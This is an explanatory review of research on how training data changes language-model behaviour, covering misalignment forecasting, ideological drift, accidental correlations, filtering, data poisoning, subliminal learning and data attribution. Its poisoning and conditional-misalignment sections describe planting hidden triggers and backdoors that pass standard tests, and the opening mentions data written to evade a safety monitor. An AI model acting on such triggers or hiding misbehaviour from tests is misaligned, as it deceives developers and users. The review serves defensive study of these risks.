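In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could predict how fine-tuning would change other models' behaviour. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured whether each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception, became clearly more common. Some datasets were harmless, while others contained bad examples that the team had written to evade a safety monitor. The forecasting models saw a description of the fine-tuned model and a sample of the data, then estimated the chance that a given misbehaviour would increase.

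Leading models did no better than chance at predicting whether fine-tuning on a dataset would increase a particular misbehaviour. On a test set in which the misbehaviour increased in exactly half the cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. Chen and colleagues built a system for this task that was right 69.7% of the time. An AI agent searches the dataset for patterns that could cause the misbehaviour, and a simple formula combines its findings with how often that misbehaviour has appeared after other fine-tuning runs and how prone the model already is to it.

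Some of these surprises can therefore be predicted in principle, but only with a specialised tool and a record of earlier experiments. Even then, the tool is wrong in three cases out of ten. The team measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, so the predictions may be less accurate for open conversation.

### From economics to everything else

Most of the training data in these experiments is recognisably bad. But in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used data that a company might reasonably choose. They wrote 200 questions about economics and fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers and another on left-leaning answers. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and did not mention parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

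Both models shifted on subjects the data never mentioned, including criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, one model moved an average of 0.19 to the right and the other 0.17 to the left. Some answers were extreme. The right-trained model attributed racial disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences, and the left-trained model argued that redistributing power usually requires violence or the threat of it. The models even changed their answers to questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The right-trained model chose options like "right" and "clockwise" 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and 42% for the left-trained one.

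Smaller and more ordinary datasets had similar effects. Fifty examples of workplace advice, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved the model almost as far left as the economics data did. Training on 50 examples that advertised food supplements, using only claims supported by research, made the model push back less when users described dangerous delusions. Its score on that measure fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Scores on school mathematics hardly changed in either case, so a company that checked only whether its model still worked would have missed both changes.

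The control model, fine-tuned on balanced economics answers, also ended up slightly to the right of the original, so balance is hard to define. The shifts were smaller in Google's Gemma 3, and a separate test based on opinion surveys showed only small movements in the expected directions. Graham and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be checked without fine-tuning. When they put five of the training examples in the original model's instructions, its answers tended to move in the same direction as after fine-tuning, though less far. On some subjects, however, only fine-tuning caused a shift.

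### Accidental correlations

A developer assembles post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach something, such as how to write code, when to refuse, or how to correct a user's mistake. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also learn patterns nobody intended. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, told users that 5+8=13 was incorrect and that the right answer was 5+8=13. The error depended on the question's wording. The model wrongly said no every time when asked "Is 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

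To find such failures, the team built a search tool called SURF. It starts with a description of a misplaced behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of possible prompt features, such as "is in Russian" or "uses technical vocabulary". In each round, the tool picks up to five features at a time and has a language model write prompts that combine them. The model under test answers, and another model scores how badly each answer fails. Features that appear in the worst failures are more likely to be picked in the next round. Within 20 rounds, the search usually settles on prompts that reliably produce the failure.

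The team found failures in every model they tested, including Claude, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. All of the final prompts for GPT-5.1 produced an unwarranted refusal, but only 1% of those for Claude Opus 4.5 did. These figures don't show how often ordinary users would run into the problem, because the search looks for the worst cases. But the failures were repeatable, since the models typically still failed in tens of percent of cases when the team reworded the prompts and tried them again many times.

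Tracing a failure to its cause requires access to the training data, so the team turned to Tülu 3, another of the Allen Institute's open models. They built a second tool, TURF, which has a language model list ten features of every prompt and ten of every response in the training data. To trace a failure, TURF identifies which feature of the response was wrong, finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data, and counts the prompt features that occur alongside them.

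Tülu 3 sometimes answered ordinary questions with computer code if they were formally worded, because it had learned to associate formal wording with requests for code. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 matches had formal, elaborate prompts. The word "elucidate", for example, appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset.

A count like that shows a correlation, so Murray and colleagues tested the cause of another failure directly. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and answers that corrected them. The model had learned to deny the premise of any question about an invention in that form. When the team retrained it with fewer of these examples, or added questions that credited the right inventor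 and had correct answers, it denied true claims less often.

Further training doesn't reliably remove these habits. One mathematics dataset contained many problems in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, with solutions that used mathematical software. Tülu 3 has no access to that software, but it would write commands for it and make up the results. Adding LaTeX to other problems, without changing their meaning, made it do this 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. The habit survived later reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in mathematics. Other accidental habits appeared in all three sizes of Tülu 3, up to 405 billion weights. Standing instructions helped more. When the team ran the search on Claude models with Anthropic's published instructions in place, it found fewer failures, and they were harder to reproduce.

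### How much of this comes from third-party data?

The clearest case is behaviour that a model picks up from its training corpus. Nobody wrote the web's stories about AI to train models. The best estimate of their effect comes from Tice and colleagues, whose models trained on ordinary and filtered data differed by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. However, the largest effect in that study came from documents that the team had generated on purpose.

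Emergent misalignment and the spread of ideology can occur even when the fine-tuning dataset is small and someone has read all of it. A manager could quickly read Graham and colleagues' 50 workplace examples and find nothing wrong with them. Third-party data probably still plays a part, because the model must already connect views on economics with views on crime, and it most likely learned that connection in pretraining. Five examples in the instructions can produce a similar shift, which supports this explanation. If so, the fine-tuner's data activates associations learned from a corpus that the fine-tuner has never seen.

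Fine-tuning on a narrow set of third-party data can also directly cause broad misalignment. Most experiments used machine-written examples, and Betley and colleagues named human-written data as a gap. Zhang and colleagues have since fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from Stack Overflow, a technical question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers did too, though to a lesser degree, so choosing the answers readers liked best did not fully prevent it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned model can also pass on its misalignment through data it generates, even filtered lists of numbers.

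Accidental correlations depend on how a developer combines datasets, whoever made them. A coding dataset full of formal language is harmless by itself but becomes a problem when the rest of the collection contains little formal language, because formal language then correlates with coding. The dataset's makers could not have known what else a developer would train on. A developer's own data can also create accidental correlations. Tülu 3's training data included just 220 prompts about its identity, which taught it that the Allen Institute had made it, and it then generated the same claim about other companies' models.

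### Are the experiments realistic?

A common objection is that fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples of one bad thing is nothing like training a real product. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives evidence for this. It examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and found that changes in their internal activity, even on unrelated text, often revealed what the training had been about. These traces completely overpowered those of ordinary chat training. The paper concludes that the effects are artificially strong, since a real developer mixes many kinds of data, and recommends adding as much unrelated data as possible to such experiments.

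Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing harmful training data with harmless data can hide misalignment without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The team saw the same pattern after diluting insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the training data. Some misalignment remained with only 5% insecure code, and also after the team fine-tuned a fully misaligned model on 10,000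 good examples.

When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of generic data, the left-leaning economics model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original on all ten political and social subjects tested. The right-leaning model differed on only two.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work at Anthropic in which emergent misalignment also appeared under realistic training conditions. Standard safety training made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Murray and colleagues also found many of the accidental correlations under realistic conditions, in commercial models that had been through their developers' full training.

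The objection still applies to the size of the effects. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and even 5% is a far larger share than a few hundred bad web pages would make up in a corpus of trillions of tokens. But dilution also makes the remaining failures harder to find. The recipe model passed the standard test, and a tester who didn't know about the poisoned fish would have had no reason to ask about the sea.

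## Can developers prevent surprises by filtering the data?

Filtering can keep a well-defined body of knowledge out of a model, and it takes little computing power. It works less well against unwanted behaviors, and it can miss small sets of documents that have a large effect.

Developers train on text that nobody has read, and filtering out the bad parts first can help. Removing most documents about AI reduced misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' models. But some of the fine-tuning datasets that changed models in unexpected ways were small enough to read in full, and they looked harmless.

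### How filters work

A keyword list is the filter that needs the least computing power. A program counts the listed terms in each document and removes or flags any document with too many. It can process billions of documents quickly, but it ignores context, so a list containing "pathogen" can flag a hospital's advice on washing hands.

A classifier, like the one that scored pages for Olmo 3, learns from labelled examples. It gives each document a probability of being unwanted, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more unwanted documents but also more good ones.

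A model judge is a large language model that reads a document and answers a question about it, such as whether the document explains how to make a virus more infectious. Of the filtering methods, it considers context the most and costs the most to run. Developers can save money by having it label a sample of documents and then training a classifier on those labels.

All three require someone to specify beforehand what is unwanted. A filter for dangerous biology will pass the retired mechanic's page on brakes even if the procedure it gives is wrong. To catch that error, a filter would need access to the correct procedure for that van.

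### What a 99% accurate filter leaves behind

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which one million are unwanted, and a filter judges 99% of each kind correctly.

| Documents | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million unwanted | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| 999 million acceptable | 9.99 million | 989.01 million |

The developer still trains on 10,000 unwanted documents and loses almost ten million acceptable ones, which make up about 91% of everything the filter removed. The accuracy figure alone is also a poor measure of how well the filter works, since a filter that removed nothing would classify 99.9% of this corpus correctly.

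A second filter with the same accuracy would reduce the 10,000 to 100, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two filters are likely to miss some of the same documents, such as those in rare languages. Whether the remaining documents matter depends on how many a model needs to learn what the filters were meant to keep out.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They wanted a model that had little knowledge of biological weapons and would still have little if someone with a copy of the weights fine-tuned it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens.

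The team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, which decided whether to remove it. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

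The researchers tested the filtered models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Choosing the longest option got 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the models rate each answer without showing them the alternatives, and in that test the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. The filtered models showed no clear loss on unrelated subjects.

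The filtered models also resisted the team's attempts to teach them the missing material, through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. It quickly wore off when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same fine-tuning had no such effect on the filtered models.

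O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run more. They suspect that getting good text to train on would be harder. The filtered models also did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web may not need the knowledge in its weights. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

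In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They had reason to think that fragments matter, because GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models, which had up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show any dangerous ability.

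On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also did less damage than removing documents did to the model's ability in biology, which they wanted to keep. The effect grew with model size, so filtering may work better on larger models, though frontier models are far outside the range they tested. Even a poor classifier could be effective if they lowered its threshold and trained for long enough, but this filtered out more good text.

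This kind of filtering makes models less useful to honest users. The filtered models gave far fewer correct answers to common health questions, as intended. Removing dangerous biology from the training data may likewise make a model less helpful to people working on vaccines.

### Knowledge and habits

Many of the surprises that worry developers are tendencies, such as flattering users or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic content were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts because they appear in only a small part of the corpus. Rudeness doesn't depend on rare facts, and a model may need some exposure to it to learn what to avoid.

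This is a hypothesis, but it fits Tice and colleagues' finding that extra examples of bad AI behaviour could leave a model slightly better behaved after post-training. Developers therefore can't assume that removing examples of a behaviour will stop the model from showing it.

### Corpora built from openly licensed text

Developers can also choose sources instead of removing documents. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse. It comes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and software. They trained two models on it, each with 7 billion weights, and these performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with a similar computing budget.

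Licences were hard to verify. People often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering, and they left out several well-known collections because of it. They also searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages that mention an open licence, but many of those pages only credited an open-licensed photograph, and their text was not free to use. The team therefore checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand, and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels individually. People can do this checking because they judge whole sources, and one decision may cover thousands of documents.

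*The German Commons* (2025), which introduces a similar collection of 154 billion tokens in German, points out that developers cannot feasibly ask every author in a web-sized corpus for consent. Choosing openly licensed text avoids this problem and lets a developer publish the corpus for others to inspect.

Training only on openly licensed text may make models worse. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares models trained in the same way on different corpora. At every model size, models trained on two openly licensed corpora, one of them derived from the Common Pile, did worse than those trained on the selected web corpora in the comparison. Models trained on a third, MixtureVitae, came close to those trained on FineWeb-Edu, a popular selection of educational web pages, but mostly because of two tests that reward training on instruction-like text. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu models scored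 0.64 and MixtureVitae models 0.59. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* concludes that licence status alone does not predict performance, since the choice and mix of text matter too.

Developers also can't tell from an open licence whether a page is true or what a model will learn from it. The Common Pile includes the Stack Exchange network, and fine-tuning on even highly upvoted answers from that network caused some broad misalignment in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

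### Predicting what the data will teach

A developer could instead try to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before training on it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, describes a way to do this for preference data in *Predictive Data Debugging*. Preference data consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. Before training, the researchers pass the pairs through a model and record which of the model's internal concepts the pairs activate. They use this to predict which behaviours the training will strengthen or weaken.

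They tested the method mainly on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs used to train the Olmo models. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models learned (R² = 0.9). The researchers could also trace a predicted change to groups of examples. In one group, a user presented a harmful request as fiction and the preferred answer complied. Ordinary training on the full dataset made models more likely to comply with such requests. By adjusting the data or the training, the researchers kept the gains in general performance without the loss of safety.

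The researchers found two other problems that they could only partly reverse. Training taught models to give web links on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented, and to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although flattery did not rise overall. The researchers also found a group of training examples that nobody would have written a test for, in which the preferred answers were stories about people's flatulence killing fish and the rejected answers were refusals.

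Goodfire's method looks more promising than Chen and colleagues' forecasting system, but the two teams measured different things. Goodfire reports on one kind of post-training and a few datasets, and it sells the tool. If the method works as well on other data and other kinds of training, developers could use it to look for unexpected things a model would learn without specifying them first, which no ordinary filter can do.

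### When a few hundred documents are enough

Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in a training corpus to change the resulting model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted documents that taught a model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. These results contradict researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison.

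The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The imaginary filter above left 40 times as many unwanted documents in the corpus. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 250 documents all reinforced the same simple link, while a filter's leftovers would affect the model in many different ways. A filter that recognised the planted documents and caught 99% of them would leave two or three, far too few to work. But planted documents are hard to recognise when nobody knows what the attacker wants.

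The finding is narrow. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives post-training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also thinks defenders have some advantage, because an attacker must commit to the documents before the developer inspects the data and the model.

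Later work suggests that the number of bad examples needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with a more complicated hidden behaviour. The behaviour never took hold with fewer than 750 bad examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and became common from about 1,000. The number of bad examples again mattered more than their share of the data. For pretraining, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a more harmful behaviour could survive ordinary post-training when 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, and that the effect was weaker at lower shares.

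Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a theory of how the number might grow with the corpus. They analyse a model with a single artificial neuron, small enough to solve exactly. Let π be the poisoned share of the data and α the strength of the trigger, meaning how much the hidden signal stands out from ordinary variation. For a given rate of success, they find:

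- α ∝ π^(−1/2) if the model's internal features stay fixed during training
- α ∝ π^(−1/4) if the model learns its own features, as modern networks do

Suppose the corpus grows a hundredfold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, so their share π falls by a factor of 100. The attacker would need a trigger 10 times as strong against a model with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong against one that learns its features. If the attacker could not make the trigger any stronger, they would have to keep π constant by increasing the number of poisoned examples in proportion to the corpus.

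Souly and colleagues saw no such growth. Their trigger may have been stronger than it needed to be, in which case the number could start to rise in much larger corpora. Or a single neuron may be too simple to represent a language model. Seddik and Seddik claim only that their theory is consistent with the large experiments.

Average error, by contrast, depends on the share of the training data that is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training data at random and found that the loss of general quality roughly followed a power law in the corrupted share. Because 250 poisoned documents are a tiny share of a large dataset, average error would probably not reveal them.

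### Traits that the text never mentions

Filtering can fail because a model can pick up a trait from text that never refers to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, and named the effect subliminal learning in 2025. In one of their experiments, described by Brodsky in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, the team gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student developed the same preference.

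The trait passed only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A likely explanation is that whatever makes the teacher favour owls also slightly changes how it continues a list of numbers. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those changes by shifting its weights in much the same direction, so it also becomes more inclined to favour owls. A model with different weights would have to shift them differently to imitate the same numbers.

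Cloud told Brodsky that developers therefore need to worry about the effect in only a limited number of settings. A company that fine-tunes a model on the output of another model with the same base would have more reason for concern than Olmo 3's makers, who trained their model on mathematics rewritten by Qwen3, which has a different base.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from one popular fine-tuning technique. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves computing power by leaving a model's original weights W₀ alone and training two much smaller matrices, B and A:

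W = W₀ + s·BA

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. The size of the smaller matrices, called the rank, limits how many independent ways the weights can change. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed best at an intermediate rank that varied with the trait, such as rank 8 for a love of cats and rank 64 for a love of eagles. When the team trained all the weights directly, the effect disappeared.

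The effect also depended on the standing instructions. In one case, the team fine-tuned a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using instructions that called the student ChatGPT. The student then named the wolf as its favourite animal 97.9% of the time with the same instructions, 13% of the time with no instructions, and under 1% of the time with instructions that called it Qwen.

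This makes subliminal learning look like an unreliable way for traits to spread, at least in the small open models that Nief and colleagues studied. They couldn't check the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Even if the effect occurs only with LoRA, it could still reach real products because LoRA is so common.

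### Clean data can make bad data worse

Adding clean data can, in some cases, strengthen the effect of whatever a filter misses instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on only those lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

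Longer training does not explain the result, because the same number of training steps on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists work by contrast. Every example in the first dataset combines the number task with the name Michael, so the examples don't show which of the two goes with German, and training tends to link German to the task. The clean lists contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

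The team used LoRA for these language models, so this experiment doesn't settle the dispute over subliminal learning. But they found the same pattern without a teacher model. They fine-tuned a model on bird names that had fallen out of use since the nineteenth century, again with the name Michael in each request. When a prompt mentioned Michael, adding modern bird names raised the share of answers in a nineteenth-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%. They also trained all the weights of a small image classifier, and it behaved similarly.

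The effect occurs only with a minimum number of bad examples and clean data that closely resembles them. Unrelated data weakened it. Those conditions could still arise when a developer buys a dataset from a vendor and adds its own examples of the same task. Testing the vendor's data alone could miss the problem, so the developer would also have to test a model trained on the final mixture.

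## Can a model's behaviour be traced back to the data that caused it?

Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour to the data that caused it, but mostly when the model learned it in post-training and they have the training data. They can rank the examples in a post-training dataset by their likely influence on the behaviour, remove the top ones and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour goes away. Nobody can afford to do this repeatedly with a frontier model's pretraining corpus, so researchers can only use those rankings to decide where to look.

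### The ideal test

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused, or most influenced, a given output. Suppose the garage chain's chatbot gives a customer a dangerous brake procedure, and someone suspects the retired mechanic's page. The ideal test is to train the model again without that page, keep everything else the same and see whether the advice changes:

effect of z = f(θ) − f(θ₋z)

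Here z is the page and f measures the behaviour, for example the probability that the model gives the dangerous advice. The original model has weights θ, and a model trained without the page has weights θ₋z.

One way to test whether a training example caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without that example and see whether the behaviour changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the gold standard but infeasible, because every example needs its own training run. Olmo 3's final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, so testing them all would take 3.15 billion runs. Two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance, so a researcher would need to train several models with each page and several without it.

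The test also covers only one kind of change to the data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing the whole data mix are different changes, and that an estimate for one doesn't hold for the others. Many of the methods that need less computation estimate the effect of giving a document slightly more weight, but someone assigning blame usually wants to know what would have happened without it.

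### Influence functions

An influence function estimates an example's effect from the finished model, without retraining. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, give the standard formula:

I = g_outputᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_train

- g_train is the gradient for the training example. It is a list with one number per weight, showing how quickly the loss on that example would change if the weight increased slightly.
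- g_output is the same kind of list for the output under investigation.
- H, the Hessian, is a table with a row and a column for every weight. It describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less credit for pushing on weights that the rest of the training data holds firmly in place.

The small ᵀ means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means that training on the example pushed the weights in a direction that also made the output more likely.

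For example, a model might have only two weights, with gradients of (2, 1) for the output, (1, 0) for page A and (0, 3) for page B. Without H, page A scores 2 × 1 = 2 and page B scores 1 × 3 = 3, so B looks more influential. But if many other documents constrain the second weight, H might have a curvature of 10 for that weight and only 1 for the first. Dividing by the curvature leaves A's score at 2 and reduces B's to 0.3, so A now looks more influential.

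For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it from compressed, stored gradients of the training examples. Storage then becomes the bottleneck. In one of the LoRIF paper's experiments, an earlier method spent 96% of its time loading stored gradients. LoRIF compresses the gradients further, which cuts storage by up to 20 times. The paper applies it to a model with 70 billion weights, using 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has about 800 times that many web documents.

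To trace an output back to its training data, Berdoz and colleagues briefly train one copy of the model to make that output more likely and another to make it less likely. They then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies, which saves them from computing a gradient for every passage. They tested the method by removing the top-ranked passages from a small collection of books (2 million tokens) and retraining a model from scratch. The loss on the original output rose more than it did when they removed passages chosen by three other methods, but they tested only four outputs.

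Activation methods compare a model's internal activity on a training example with its activity when it shows the behaviour. They take much less computing power than methods that need gradients of the training data, but similar activity is only a clue, and someone still has to retrain the model to find out whether the example mattered.

### Searching for matching text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per response:

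1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data. A sorted index makes this fast, much as alphabetical order does in a dictionary.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the response.

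Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat these documents as causes of the response. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found documents with the same wording. The match shows only that the wording was in the training data, and the model could have learned the fact from any of those documents or from pages that put it differently.

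An influential document may also look nothing like the output. Matlin and colleagues cite research in which influential examples supported an answer without stating the fact that was asked for. For instance, many biographies of people born in Warsaw could make "Warsaw" a more likely answer to a question about where someone else was born.

An exact search can miss the source when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool worked well on fragments of seven tokens but did much worse than a competing method on fragments longer than 15, because every new name broke up the match. A chatbot that paraphrased the mechanic's advice would cause the same problem.

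### When two pages teach the same thing

Even the ideal test can miss a cause. Suppose pages A and B describe the same dangerous brake procedure, and either is enough to teach it to the model.

| Pages in the training data | Does the model give the dangerous procedure? |
|---|---|
| Neither | No |
| A only | Yes |
| B only | Yes |
| A and B | Yes |

The developer trained on both pages. If it removes only A and retrains, the model still gives the dangerous procedure, which it learned from B. Removing only B has no effect either, for the same reason. Removing both would stop the behaviour, so the pages together are the whole cause. Each page's author could truthfully say that the model would have given the same advice without their page. Courts face the same difficulty when either of two acts would have caused the harm on its own. *Integrated Influence* (2025) makes the general point that removing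 one example takes away only the information unique to it.

One solution is to average each page's contribution over every combination of the other pages. A adds the full effect when B is absent and nothing when B is present, so it scores one half, as does B. But each combination would need its own training run, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra page. Fifty pages would need more than a million billion runs.

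Adding up separate scores can cause the opposite error. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that many practical methods, including common influence functions, score a group of examples by summing their individual scores, which can count near-copies repeatedly. If fifty versions of one page each got a high score, the total would exaggerate the effect of removing all fifty.

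*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured a similar problem with documents in a model's prompt instead of its training data. Each prompt contained the relevant fact in more than one place. In 41% to 56% of cases, hiding one copy didn't change the answer but hiding every copy did. Redundancy is probably common in web text too. The Olmo 3 team removed copies and near-copies, but if fifty people had described the same wrong brake procedure in their own words, all fifty descriptions would remain.

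### How accurate are the methods?

Researchers can test attribution methods by teaching a model invented facts, because they then know which documents it learned them from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, and varied the number of training documents for each fact.

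With one document per invented fact, TRAK, a well-known gradient method, ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, its top 50 results included fewer than a tenth of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. When irrelevant documents worded like the test questions were added, TRAK found almost none of the right documents. Keyword search beat most of the gradient methods, but mainly because the facts had distinctive names.

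Yu and colleagues found that the methods were averaging over whole documents when only a few tokens contained the fact. The usual loss made this worse because its gradient includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. When that probability is 99%, the token contributes only a hundredth as much as it would without the factor. The team removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, this raised the share of correct documents found by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points.

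They also tested retrained models on an outside benchmark. When they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest, factual accuracy dropped by 8% with the original scoring and by 40% with the new scoring. The same model and corpus can therefore produce quite different lists of influential documents, depending on a choice of scoring method that few courts or regulators could assess. The team urges caution in using existing methods for copyright disputes or for tracing emergent misalignment.

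In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) ran a test closer to what an investigator would do. They further trained nine open models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and rewritten versions of them, then asked the models questions about the articles. They used each attribution method to list the ten documents most likely to have supplied the answer. Some decoy documents had the same subject and style as the real source but lacked the fact needed to answer the question.

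| How the question was asked | Source in top ten, best standard search | Source in top ten, specially trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 56% | 77% |
| Within a role-play | 43% | 63% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 37% | 59% |
| With words swapped for unrelated ones | 39% | 44% |
| Indirectly | 12% | 18% |

On average, the ranker listed the right source 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best standard search. The team had trained it on responses whose sources they knew, an advantage an investigator would normally lack. It also searched only a few thousand invented articles and their variants, rather than billions of web pages. The team describes the system as an aid for human auditors and says a high rank doesn't prove that a document caused an output.

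### Attribution from the outside

All these methods require the training data, and most also require the model's weights. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked whether an outsider without the weights could instead use a stand-in model trained on the same data. To measure accuracy, they trained the real model separately on 50 random parts of the dataset and checked how well the attribution scores predicted the results. An accuracy of 1 means the predictions ranked the results perfectly, and 0 means they were useless.

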